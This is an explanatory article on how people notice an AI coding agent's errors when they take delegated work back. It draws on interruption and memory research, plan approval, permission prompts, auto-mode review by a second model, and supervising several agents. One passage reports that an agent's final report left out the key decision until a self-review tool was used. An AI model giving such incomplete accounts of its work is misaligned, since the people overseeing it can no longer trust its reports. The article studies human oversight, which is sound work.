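# Human attention and error when people take work back from AI agents

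## What a handoff between a person and an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out a multi-step task by taking actions, such as editing files, running programs or operating a web browser. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a request and leaves any action to the user. The field has no agreed definition of an agent; *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, defines one as an AI system equipped with tools that let it act. People hand an agent a piece of work, often turn to something else, and come back to approve, correct or accept the result. Whether they notice the agent's mistakes at that point is a question for human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the relevant evidence is older than AI agents and comes from studies of interrupted office work, hospital shift changes, and partly automated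 aircraft and cars.

Delegation of this kind is spreading quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that the number of weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Each week, more than one user in ten ran three or more agents at once at some point, which is more than anyone can follow closely as they run. Jin, Fu and colleagues point out in *Calm Agent* (2026) that a task may go on for minutes or hours while the user attends to it for a few seconds at a time.

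Suppose a developer needs a function that calculates what each member of a club owes. An approved charge adds to the member's total, a refund subtracts from it, and a cancelled charge doesn't change it. The developer gives the job to a coding agent, works on something else for twenty minutes, and comes back to a complete function that passes all its tests. But the code ignores refunds as if they were cancelled charges. For a member who was charged $50 and then refunded $50, the function returns $50 instead of zero. This is a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks and gives no outward sign.

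In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted this defect in one of the Python tasks they gave to 36 people working with a coding agent. Participants in the experiment did not step away from the work, so the twenty minutes are an addition here, but a plausible one. In interviews the researchers held before the experiment, one person described prompting an agent, turning to other things and coming back only to look over the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

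Twenty minutes was a long run for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the company measured it in late 2025 and early 2026. Half of all turns, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, ended within about 45 seconds, and at the peak only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. But the developer may not return when the agent stops. If the agent stops to ask a question after four minutes and the developer returns after twenty, the question waits sixteen minutes.

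### The handoff points

A handoff point is a moment when responsibility or a decision passes between the person and the agent. A quick job may have only two, the delegation and the final return. A longer job can also include approval of a plan, permission prompts and questions. The person needs to know different things at each point.

To delegate a task, the developer types something like "total each member's charges, taking account of refunds and cancellations". In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) say this gives the agent authority to carry out the task and considerable discretion over how to do it. They consider this discretion unavoidable because people delegate in ordinary language, which leaves most of the method open. The developer must know the requirement well enough to state it, and must also notice what the instruction leaves out. Noticing the omissions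 is harder, because a rule as familiar as "refunds reduce the total" hardly seems to need writing down.

Some agents can draft a plan before they change anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, as Anthropic documents it, the agent explores the files and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the user approves. The user can approve the plan and let the agent continue, approve it but review each edit, or send it back. In the example, the plan reads "group entries by member, handle refunds and cancellations by status, run the tests". To judge it, the developer must compare it with the requirement and notice what it leaves open. Nothing in the plan is wrong, but the agent has not yet made the choice that will matter. Experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), but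 this shortcut is reliable only to the extent that the plan is specific.

After approving the plan, the developer turns to other work and is thinking about another problem when the agent's next message arrives. That message may be a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a single action before the agent takes it. OpenAI says Codex can work inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, and ask when it needs to go outside it. If the agent wants to install a package, the developer must know what the command does, what it could damage and whether the job requires it. The developer can answer correctly without remembering the refund rule, but that answer doesn't fix the refund error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also describes prompts that come too often, are too technical, or arrive after the meaningful decision has been made.

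When the agent asks a question, by contrast, the person may have the missing knowledge. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of two coding agents that stop at the same time. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both questions wait for the same person. An agent can sometimes find such an answer in old records or tests, though the search may fail, and Wang and colleagues work out mathematically when it should search, ask or carry on with other parts of the job. They assume that every human answer is correct, which is reasonable for a study of timing but leaves out the difficulty that a returning person faces. Had the billing agent asked "should refunded entries count towards the total?", a developer deep in another problem might well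 have typed "no", meaning that the refunded money should not count, and the agent would have taken this as an instruction to write the bug.

Questions of this kind are common. When Anthropic analyzed why Claude Code stopped, it found that the most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before an action. The products have since moved towards fewer stops. Most new Claude Code sessions now begin in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic defended this change partly on the ground that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of plans. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep going without asking clarifying questions. When a decision no longer reaches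 the person during the run, they can learn of it only when the agent hands the work back at the end.

At the final return, the developer needs to know what the original goal was, what the agent did, and whether the evidence supports the claim that the work is complete. Part of the evidence is a set of passing tests, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists believing that code is correct because it passes its unit tests as one of the shortcuts developers take. The trace, a record of the agent's steps, reasoning and actions that a person can inspect, provides more evidence. The step where the agent decided to skip refunded entries along with cancelled ones is somewhere in twenty minutes of trace. The agent did not need permission for that decision, because permission systems govern actions and this was a choice about how to interpret the task.

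*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a tool for finding such choices. It makes Codex review its own run for decisions that the plan or prompt left open, departures from the planned approach, and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. In five research tasks adapted from real problems, Codex disclosed the key issue to the user only when it ran with the tool. A final report can therefore omit what the returning person most needs to know, though five hand-picked cases cannot show how often this happens.

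### The steps of catching an error

The developer returns to find that the tests pass. To catch the refund error, the developer must first decide to look beyond those tests, and then choose a check that could expose it. Rerunning the supplied example would not, and a general request that the agent check its own code probably wouldn't either. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that even a sensible test that includes a cancelled charge gives the right result, because cancelled charges should be skipped. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund does expose the error, as does carefully reading the lines that handle refunds. The developer must then recognise that the 50 on the screen should be a 0. The repair follows, with another run to confirm it.

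Dissanayake and colleagues followed participants through these steps and saw some attempts fail at each one. This table uses invented percentages to show how the failures accumulate.

| Situation on return | Decides to look | Chooses a check that could expose the error | Recognises what it shows | Fixes it | Catches the error overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule fresh in mind | 90% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 32% |
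| The same, with a reminder to check | 100% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 36% |
| Refund rule forgotten | 90% | 25% | 60% | 90% | 12% |

Each figure applies only to people who got through the previous step, so the figures can be multiplied: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.324. Of a hundred developers, 90 look, 45 run a check that could work, 36 understand the result and about 32 end up with correct code. The other two thirds ship the bug, even though no single step looks alarming. A reminder to check helps only those who would not have looked at all, and most of them then run a useless check or misread a useful one. Forgetting the refund rule does far more damage, because developers use the rule both to choose a test and to interpret its result. A researcher who recorded only whether people checked the agent's work would see no difference between the top row and the bottom one.

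A developer who accepts the faulty function has shown overreliance, which here means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, and as mostly unintentional. A questionnaire about trust is therefore not enough to establish overreliance, because a developer can report distrusting the agent and still merge its faulty code, or trust it completely and come to no harm because the code happens to be right. Some researchers also count handing over a task that the person should have kept, but the definition here excludes that.

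### Three situations that the evidence comes from

Hardly anyone has studied a case exactly like the billing one, in which a person is really away, an agent works the whole time, and the person returns to a defect that triggers no warning. Most of the evidence comes from situations that share some of these features.

The longest line of research concerns people who resume their own paused task, such as a programmer who is writing a billing function by hand when the phone rings. *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) divides such an episode into parts. The interruption lag is the time between the signal that an interruption is coming and the start of the other task, here between the first ring and the conversation. The resumption lag is the time between leaving the interrupting task and the first action on the original one. A person can use the interruption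 lag to prepare, by rehearsing what they were doing or fixing in mind what they were about to do. Memory for the task fades during the call, so on return the programmer depends on resumption cues, which are anything in view that helps to recall where the task stood, such as a cursor in the middle of a half-typed line. Nobody has changed the code during the call, so everything the programmer needs is either on the screen or something the programmer once knew.

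A nurse who takes over a ward, or a developer who inherits a colleague's half-written function, has no earlier knowledge of the work to recall. They know this, and their colleague can usually fill them in and answer questions. What they learn depends on what the colleague thinks to mention and what they think to ask.

The developer who returns to the agent's work has forgotten some of what they need, such as the exact rule for refunds or the worry about refunds that came up while writing the instruction. They never knew other things, above all that the agent had grouped refunds with cancellations. A cue can bring back what the developer forgot, but the trace or a summary has to supply any decision they never saw. To see that the decision was wrong, the developer must then compare it with the refund rule, which they have forgotten. A summary that reads "skips refunded and cancelled entries"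 is accurate and complete, but it reveals the error only to a reader who remembers that refunds must reduce the total.

Preparation also helps less when a developer returns to an agent's work than when they return from a phone call. The developer may have left knowing the next step, but the agent has since done it, and the right next step now depends on what the agent did. A nurse on a new ward knows to ask, but the developer may not realize how much they don't know, because the project is their own and the file looks familiar. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) describes software that gives each agent's work a fixed place in a virtual room, and acknowledges that a familiar desk may make people feel that they understand work they have not checked.

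When the developer returns, they lack situation awareness, which is knowledge of a system's present state, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. The term is common in research on pilots and drivers. A driver who takes back control from an automated car also returns to a situation that changed while a machine was in control. The driver has only seconds to act but can see the road, while the developer can take all afternoon but sees only the word "done", which is accurate. Jin and colleagues want interfaces to make critical changes, such as a blocked task, obvious to users who did not see them happen. The refund decision would not appear on such a display, because the agent did not run into a problem.

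### Time lost and errors missed

Studies of interruption very often report the resumption lag. It is easy to measure and reflects real lost time, but it is a poor measure of whether the person catches mistakes. For example, one developer returning to the billing function might glance at the passing tests and accept after fifteen seconds. Another might spend six minutes rereading the request, try a charge with an equal refund, and find the bug. The careless developer may even have the shorter resumption lag, since clicking "accept" counts as a first action on the original task.

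Hapuarachchi and Edwards have planned, but not yet run, a study that takes this difference into account. Participants will leave several small projects and come back to them twice, once after a short break and again the next day. While they are away, the agents will have asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected. A return will count as correct only if the participant states the goal, describes what has changed and gives the agent a suitable next step. Quickly accepting the faulty billing function would therefore count as a failure. Most older studies of interruption did not need to score returns this way, because nobody had changed the work while the person was away.

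## Models of forgetting a task and of supervising several agents

To judge what the agent did with refunds, the returning developer has to remember the refund rule. Much of the research on interrupted work starts from a theory of how people forget such things, which Altmann and Trafton (2002) proposed in *Memory for goals*. They define a goal as an intention to finish a task, bring about some state of the world or take an action, and they treat goals as ordinary memories, which fade with time and interfere with each other. Earlier theories often kept goals in a special store called a stack, where the newest goal lies on top and the older one underneath is still intact when the person has dealt with the newest. With such a memory, people would never forget what they had been doing before an interruption.

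### How a goal fades and what brings it back

Every goal in the model has an activation, a number that expresses how readily it comes to mind. The most active goal at any moment directs what the person does. Activation depends on how often the person has used the goal and how old it is:

m = ln(n/√T)

Here m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and T is the number of seconds since they formed it. Activation rises with each use and falls over time, though more and more slowly. A goal that becomes four times as old needs twice as many uses to keep the same activation. The threshold for retrieval is zero, and below it an attempt to remember the goal fails unless a reminder raises its activation.

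Suppose the developer spends ten minutes on the billing request before delegating it, and thinks of the refund rule 30 times.

| Moment | T in seconds | √T | Activation | Chance that one attempt to recall succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On leaving | 600 | 24.5 | 0.20 | 66% |
| After 20 minutes away | 1,800 | 42.4 | −0.35 | 24% |
| After four hours away | 15,000 | 122.5 | −1.41 | 1% |

The last column relies on the model's assumption that activation fluctuates randomly from moment to moment. With the logistic distribution and spread of 0.3 from Altmann and Trafton's simulation, the chance that activation exceeds the threshold is 1/(1 + e^(−m/0.3)).

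By this calculation, the rule falls below the threshold five minutes after the developer leaves. But the equation simplifies by assuming evenly spaced uses over the goal's whole life, and this developer stopped thinking about refunds on turning to other work. The full equation, which adds up a separate, fading contribution from each use, predicts faster forgetting. On the same scale it gives about −0.9 after twenty minutes and −2.1 after four hours, and the rule falls below the threshold after roughly half a minute. Neither set of figures is reliable enough to plan a working day around. In both versions, though, the steepest loss comes early, so the developer may forget much of what they knew during even a short absence.

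In this model, a person who forgets a goal usually retrieves an older one instead, because old goals stay in memory. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competing goal the interference level. If the developer spends the twenty minutes on a second task and thinks of its goal at the same rate as before, that goal has 60 uses in 1,200 seconds and an activation of 0.55. The refund rule's activation is well below that, at −0.35, so when the developer returns to the billing function, the second task's goal is more likely to come to mind.

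Rehearsal works against this. In the model, a person doing nothing else can call a goal to mind about ten times a second, so a second or two of concentration strengthens it considerably. But a goal that is strengthened too much intrudes later, when the person has moved on to something else. A person can also rehearse while away. Thinking about refunds thirteen more times during the twenty minutes, or about once every minute and a half, would keep the rule just above the threshold. Rehearsal was the main strategy that participants reported in *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance* (Altmann and Trafton, 2015), but they knew they would soon have to carry on from the same place. A developer who delegates a job to stop thinking about it has less reason to rehearse.

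Without rehearsal, the person needs a cue to recall the goal. The cue only works if the person had it and the goal in mind together before leaving, and notices it again on return. A cue is weak if it also points to many other goals. These conditions make the interruption lag so important in the theory, because those few seconds are the last chance to connect a goal with something that will still be there afterwards. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton describe an experiment in which people resumed faster if they could see the task for eight seconds before the interruption than if the screen went blank.

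A developer who delegates usually chooses when to leave, so they can make the interruption lag as long as they like. The instruction they typed should be a good cue, because it was on the screen while they were thinking about refunds. The agent's closing summary was not there at that point, but its wording may still help, because the model also allows cues that rest on long-standing knowledge. Anyone who has kept accounts connects the word "refund" with a minus sign. That kind of knowledge would not help the developer recall a rule peculiar to this one club. If the model is right, developers should remember more when an interface shows the original request beside the finished work than when it shows the finished work alone.

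Altmann and Trafton tested the theory on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To free a large disk, the player must move the smaller ones while remembering the goal of moving the large one. A computer simulation of the model accounted for 95% of the variation in the time people took over each move in five-disk puzzles. With its memory for goals switched off, that fell to 52%. Without further adjustment, the simulation also predicted errors, averaging 17.7 moves for four disks and 50.6 for five, compared with 19.2 and 53.5 for people. A rival simulation that kept its goals in a stack matched the timing equally well but never made a wrong move.

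This is good evidence about forgetting over seconds. Most moves took two or three seconds, and a typical goal had to be remembered for five to ten. Four hours is more than a thousand times as long. Other tests of the theory have used even shorter gaps. For example, *Very Brief Interruptions Result in Resumption Cost* (Monk, Boehm-Davis and Trafton, 2004) studied interruptions of a quarter of a second to five seconds. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) applies the theory to remembering to do something later, as a developer must after thinking "I'll try a refund when it's finished".

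The 2015 model covers procedures whose steps have a fixed order. To find the next step, a person recalls the step they just did, then looks up what follows it in their long-term knowledge of the procedure. A slip in either operation can cause a sequence error, in which the person loses their place and does the wrong step next. After delegating, the person has no step of their own to start the look-up from, because the agent did the latest ones.

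### Losing a half-finished thought

Another account of interruption is based on the problem state, a smaller unit than the goal. *The problem state* (Medema, 2012) defines it as a temporary representation of an intermediate step of a task. For example, someone adding 47 and 38 in their head works out that 7 and 8 make 15, then must hold on to the 1, which is the problem state, while adding the tens. *The problem state bottleneck* (Borst, 2012) models a theory in which the mind has room for only one problem state at a time. A second task that needs its own problem state pushes the 1 into ordinary memory, where it fades like anything else. The person can then try to recall it, which is quick but unreliable, or add 7 and 8 again, which is slower but safer.

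The two accounts differ on which interruptions do harm. Suppose the person is halfway through the sum when the phone rings, and they listen to hold music for two minutes. Listening requires no intermediate result, so in the problem-state account they should still remember the 1. In the goal equation, T has grown by 120 seconds and activation has dropped, unless the person used the time to rehearse. If a colleague instead asks them to work out a tip, which takes ten seconds, the activation of a goal that is already several minutes old barely changes, but the tip calculation displaces the 1 at once. Had the colleague asked just after the person wrote down the answer, there would have been no problem state to lose. The goal equation has no term for this effect of timing.

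The accounts are compatible, and researchers have combined them. In *A Process-Model Account of Task Interruption and Resumption*, Salvucci, Monk and Trafton (2009) treat the problem state as what people store when interrupted and recall afterwards, and they use computer models to study when people store it. In a combined account, the first few seconds of an interruption displace the half-finished thought, which then fades over the following minutes.

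Under the problem-state account, an agent's permission prompt can disrupt the developer's other task. The prompt may arrive in the middle of a calculation, and judging whether a command is safe takes an intermediate step or two of its own, so even a ten-second approval can make the developer lose their place. An interface could reduce the disruption by delaying non-urgent prompts until the developer reaches a natural break, or by keeping the half-finished work in view.

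Reconstructing a forgotten detail is also less safe after delegation than in mental arithmetic. A person who adds 7 and 8 again gets 15 again because the digits have not changed. But if a developer forgets the rule for refunds and the agent's code skips refunded entries, the developer may read the code and conclude that skipping them was the rule, even if the agent made a mistake. The original request is a safer source if the developer wrote the rule there.

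### How many agents one person can supervise

People who run several agents are also short of time for each return, a problem that engineers first met with robots. Olsen and Goodrich's measure, called fan-out, estimates how many robots one person can keep busy. In its usual form it compares the time a robot can run unattended with the time a person must spend on it at each visit:

fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

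If each AI agent works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one developer can supervise 10/2 + 1 = 6 agents. While one agent runs, the developer has time to attend to the other five.

Two minutes is optimistic if the developer has forgotten what the agent was doing. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied operators of several uncrewed aircraft, extended the formula to include the time that aircraft spend waiting. An aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another one or is recovering lost situation awareness. They add this waiting time to the attention time in the denominator. If the developer needs three minutes to re-orient before the two minutes of useful attention, fan-out falls by half, to 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3 agents.

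The extended formula still treats those three minutes as a constant. The memory models suggest that re-orientation takes longer after a longer absence or more competing work, and each additional agent increases both. A developer who takes on a fourth agent to fill idle time may therefore need longer visits to all four. Agents also finish at irregular intervals, so when two stop at the same time, one has to wait even if the average workload is manageable.

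A more serious problem with using fan-out to decide how many agents a person can supervise well is that it measures how many agents stay busy, and a supervisor can always raise that number by checking less carefully. Someone who accepts every result after fifteen seconds, without re-orienting at all, has a fan-out of 600/15 + 1 = 41, but would also accept the faulty billing function. So when usage records show people running three or more agents at once, we can't tell from the number alone whether they re-orient quickly or have stopped trying.

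### When an agent should interrupt

In the model from Wang and colleagues, the agents' choices affect the demand for attention, which the fan-out formula takes as given. In each of the model's equal time periods, an agent can either search old records for the missing information or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question to the person, who is available in any period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question per period. The model applies a penalty for each period in which a task is unfinished and for each search, question sent and answer given.

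Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer, so an agent with nothing else to do should search until it has failed a certain number of times and then ask the person. That number depends on how bad it is to interrupt them. In one worked case, the agent should ask at once if a notification is no worse than one and a half periods of delay, but only after three failed searches if it is as bad as eight periods.

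Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other useful work can bother the person more than an agent with none. An agent with no other work wastes its time while it waits for an answer, so it may as well search first. An agent with other work has to put that work aside to search but can continue it while waiting for an answer, so it may do better to ask straight away.

Letting an agent withdraw its questions can have a similar effect. Some interfaces make an agent stop searching once it has asked a question. Wang and colleagues compare this with a design in which the agent keeps searching while it waits, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. In their example, the person is available half the time, the records contain the answer half the time, and one search is enough to find out whether they do. They assign a penalty of 1 to each period of delay, each notification and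 each answer, and a penalty of 0.1 to each search.

| | Question cannot be withdrawn | Question can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Best first move | Search | Ask |
| Chance that the agent sends a question | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that the person has to answer one | 50% | 75% |
| Average periods to finish the task | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Average total cost | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent in the right-hand column asks twice as often but has a lower total cost. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents and interfaces should not be judged only by how rarely they ask questions. The number of questions is also a poor guide to how much attention an agent uses, because a quarter of the questions in this example disappear before anyone answers them. The researchers advise letting agents withdraw questions. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting they tried with repeated searches, and in 19% to 40% of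 those settings it also led the person to answer more questions.

The saving in the example is small, however, and depends on the cost of an answer. If an answer cost 1.2 instead of 1, the two designs would tie at 3.70, and above 1.2 the agent should search first in both. A developer who must recover the context of a job before answering could easily take a fifth longer than one who has it fresh in mind, but the model gives each answer the same cost however long the person has been away. A question that is sent and then withdrawn also interrupts the person. The model includes the cost of the notification, but not of any error that the distraction causes in other work.

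With several agents, the person also has to decide which question to answer first, and the most urgent one isn't always the right choice. Wang and colleagues construct a case with an urgent task whose answer is probably in the records and a less urgent one whose answer probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer the urgent question first. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, they should start with the less urgent of the original two, because the agent on the urgent task will probably find the answer itself, leaving the person free for the third. Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. Such a method could sensibly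 order the questions waiting for a returning developer, but the developer would still have to understand each one.

### Work that changes during the absence

When the Tower of Hanoi simulation retrieves an outdated goal to move a disk to a peg where the disk already sits, it treats the goal as complete and turns to a larger disk. This rule is safe in the puzzle because the goal required only that the disk be on that peg, and the player put it there. A developer returning to a task can reason in the same way. They remember that the function should handle refunds, see a line in the new code that deals with refunds, and move on without noticing that the line is the bug.

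The problem-state account has the same limit, since it describes people recovering a thought about a task that has not changed. The extended fan-out formula includes time to catch up, but it allows the same three minutes whether the agent has corrected one line or rewritten the file, and it assumes that the developer understands the work by then. In the model from Wang and colleagues, the agents make progress while the person is away, but the person never needs to learn what the agents did because every answer is correct regardless.

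None of these models covers a person who returns to a task that has changed and has to work out what is different. Such a model would have to represent separately the state in which the person left the task, the state it is in after the agent's work, and the state the person believes it is in on returning.

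## Experiments and field studies of people resuming interrupted work

Psychologists have tested the memory models mostly on people who resume their own paused task. Because nobody changes the task while they are away, any extra errors must come from the absence itself.

### Losing one's place in a procedure

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), asked how short an interruption can be and still do harm. Their 300 students repeated a seven-step procedure whose initials spell UNRAVEL. Each screen showed a letter and a digit, and at each step the student pressed a key to classify some feature of them. The U step was for whether one character was underlined or in italics, the N step for whether the letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet, the R step for whether one character was red or yellow, and so on to L, after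 which the procedure began again. The word gave students the order of the steps, but every screen allowed all seven, so they could tell which was next only by remembering which they had just done.

Each step had its own pair of keys, so a single keypress showed both which step the student thought was due and whether they had answered it correctly. When the N step was due, a student who pressed "r" had made a sequence error. One who pressed "n" for the letter X had picked the right step but answered it wrongly, because X is far from the start of the alphabet.

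About every six steps, a new screen appeared, and the student had to type a short code on it before returning to the task. Two hundred students typed four characters each time, and the other hundred typed two.

| | Four characters | Two characters |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the interruption | 4.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Sequence errors on the first step afterwards | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Sequence errors on later steps | 1.8% | 2.0% |
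| Wrong answers to the right step | No increase | No increase |
| Time taken over the first step afterwards | 3.04 seconds, against 2.73 for later steps | No increase |

The longer interruption tripled sequence errors. The shorter one, typing two letters, doubled them even though it took no longer than an ordinary step of the task. Students made errors on about six in a hundred returns after the longer interruption, compared with two in a hundred without an interruption. The error rate dropped quickly on later steps, but students may still have been in the wrong place, because the researchers scored each step against the one before it. A student who skipped a step and carried on from there was counted as making only one error.

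The two-letter interruption made students less accurate without noticeably slowing them down, so timing alone would have missed the harm. Earlier experiments had usually found the opposite, with people slower after an interruption but no less accurate. Altmann and colleagues suggest that many of those experiments had richer displays, which let people work out where they had been if they took the time. The UNRAVEL task gave students no such clues, and the experimenters told anyone who scored above 90% in a block to go faster.

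Students made small judgements, such as whether X is near the start of the alphabet, just as well straight after an interruption as at any other time. Everything they needed for these judgements was in view, with the characters on the screen and a sheet of rules beside the computer throughout. They only had to remember their place, and that was what they lost. Similarly, a brief phone call shouldn't make a developer checking an agent's work worse at seeing that $50 is not zero, provided the refund rule is on the screen when the developer returns. If it isn't, the developer has to remember the rule, as the students had to remember their place.

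Reviewing also involves some place-keeping. Suppose the agent has changed eight files and the phone rings when the developer has read four. On returning, the developer may reread the fourth, which wastes a minute, or skip to the sixth, leaving the fifth unread. An interface that marks each file as read removes this problem, but it does not help the developer remember a check they meant to make and had not written down.

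### Longer and harder interruptions

The UNRAVEL interruptions lasted a few seconds. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis studied what happens as interruptions get longer in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (2008). Students programmed a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared, and the student had to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse until the recorder came back. In the first experiment, with 12 students and interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds, the first click after an interruption took 1.5 seconds on average, compared with 0.9 seconds between clicks in uninterrupted work.

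The second experiment extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. The resumption lag rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly, closely following a logarithmic curve:

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189.4 × ln(length of interruption in seconds)

This gives resumption times of 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58 seconds. The curve began to level off between 13 and 23 seconds, which agrees with the memory-for-goals model's prediction that people forget fastest at the start. This leveling off may also explain why Gillie and Broadbent (1989) found no harm from interruptions of 30 seconds and nearly three minutes. Both durations are on the flat part of the curve, and they compared times and errors over the whole task, which would hide a half-second delay.

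The same formula gives a resumption lag of 2.4 seconds after an absence of twenty minutes. Monk and colleagues draw no conclusions beyond one minute, and this result shows why others shouldn't either. The next click on a recorder whose buttons are all in view is much easier to recall than the requirements of a billing function.

In the second experiment, errors also rose with the length of the interruption, from 2% after 3 seconds to 10% after 38 or 58 seconds. The researchers counted a first click as an error if it departed from the student's usual order of working. The other two experiments found no reliable effect of length on errors, but their interruptions lasted at most 13 seconds. The second experiment had only 11 students, so it is better evidence that errors rise with longer interruptions than of how much they rise.

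The third experiment varied what people did during the interruption. Some of the 36 students looked at a blank screen, some followed the aeroplane, and some listened to a series of letters and said whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. Their average resumption lags were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds respectively. The letter task left people almost no capacity to rehearse, and their first click was wrong 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the blank screen and 1% for the aeroplane. The resumption lag also grew more than three times as fast with the length of the interruption in the letter group as in the blank-screen group. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, likewise found that people took longer to resume a planning puzzle after longer or more complex interruptions.

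On this evidence, a developer who delegates the billing function and then debugs something else should remember less of the function than one who goes to make coffee. *On the Nature of Interruptions in Complex Dynamic Tasks* describes an exception. In its air traffic control simulation, interruptions slowed people down, but a demanding memory task slowed them no more than a blank screen did. Perhaps rehearsing the old state of a changing situation is of little use, even to someone with nothing else to do. This explanation would also apply to a developer whose agent is at work, though the experiment was not designed to test it.

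The timing of an interruption also matters. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025), 48 students learned a fixed sequence of six small tasks, arranged in two groups of three, and were interrupted for two or four seconds before the second, third or fourth task. Interruptions were most disruptive before the third task, the last in its group. They were less disruptive before the fourth, where a new group began, but also before the second, so the break between groups was not the only better time to interrupt. People who work with agents choose when to delegate, so this finding matters mainly for when the agent sends them messages.

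An interruption may do more than slow a person's first action on returning to a task. Monk (2004), in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*, found that disruption continued after people had resumed, so a person can still not be working normally after the resumption lag is over.

### Preparing to leave

If forgetting starts at once, people should benefit from a moment to prepare. Trafton and colleagues tested this on 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who planned tank missions on a computer while talking aloud. Thirty times over three sessions, a simulated radar screen replaced the plan, and participants had to classify aircraft on it for about half a minute. Eight participants first got a warning, a pair of eyes flashing in a corner of the screen, and then had eight seconds in which they could look at the plan but not change it. The other nine went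 straight to the radar.

The people with a warning used it to prepare, though nobody had told them to. They prepared aloud before about 13 of their 30 interruptions, while the others did some preparation during about 3. They also resumed roughly four seconds faster in the first session, but the difference was no longer significant in the second and third because the people without a warning had learned to resume almost as quickly. The warning itself took eight seconds, so it never saved time overall. The study did not report whether the warning prevented errors in the plans.

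Of the preparatory remarks, 62% were about what to do next and 38% were about the current state of the task. One participant, whose tank was carrying too much, resolved to adjust the munitions "when I come back". The same habit could help a developer, provided they plan a check and not the next piece of work, which the agent will do. A note such as "When it comes back, try a charge with an equal refund" might help them catch the billing error. But *The mazing race* (2023), which tested people on a maze-like series of decisions, found that time to prepare helped only those who had a clear strategy for the task. A developer with no idea how to test the function would gain little from pausing before delegating it.

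### Resuming too fast

People can also use the time after an interruption to recover, but they often don't. In *Recovering from an interruption* (2013), Brumby and colleagues interrupted a routine data-entry task with mental arithmetic. In one experiment, they varied how much time people lost when they made an error. When errors lost them more time, people resumed more slowly and made fewer errors. Resuming slowly may prevent errors, or people who are trying harder may just be both slower and more accurate.

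In the other experiment, the system stopped people from continuing for ten seconds after each interruption. They made significantly fewer errors on resuming, because the lockout prevented fast, careless returns. Without it, people had been resuming too soon. This strongly supports the view that a short resumption lag can be a bad sign.

In data entry, a ten-second lockout gives people enough time to remember or work out which field comes next. Disabling the "approve" button for ten seconds after a developer returns would not help someone who never knew how the agent handled refunds, because they have nothing to remember and the disabled button gives them no information. Someone answering thirty prompts a day would also spend five minutes waiting, and might well learn to look at something else.

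Tan and Nov (2026), in *Counting the Wait*, studied a different kind of pause, in which people wait for a computer to finish. They gave 425 people in the United States two sets of 15 questions about pictures of coloured shapes, such as how many spheres were made of the same material as the blue cylinder. Between the sets, each person waited 10, 30 or 60 seconds while the screen counted up, counted down or showed no time.

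People rated their frustration at an average of 31 out of 100 with a countdown and 24 with a display that counted up. Waits felt longer with no display than with a countdown. But neither the display nor the length of the wait significantly affected scores on the second set.

The study does not show that waiting is harmless, because every participant waited and there was no group without a wait to compare them with. The wait also fell at a natural break, and each question stood alone with its picture in view, so people had nothing to remember from one set to the next. The UNRAVEL results would also predict no effect in those conditions. Tan and Nov excluded people who answered fewer than 80% of the questions, a few of whom may have wandered off during the wait. The study does show that a better-looking wait is not evidence of a better return, so a designer who tests an agent's progress display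 by asking users how they liked it will not learn whether they catch more errors.

### Frequent interruptions

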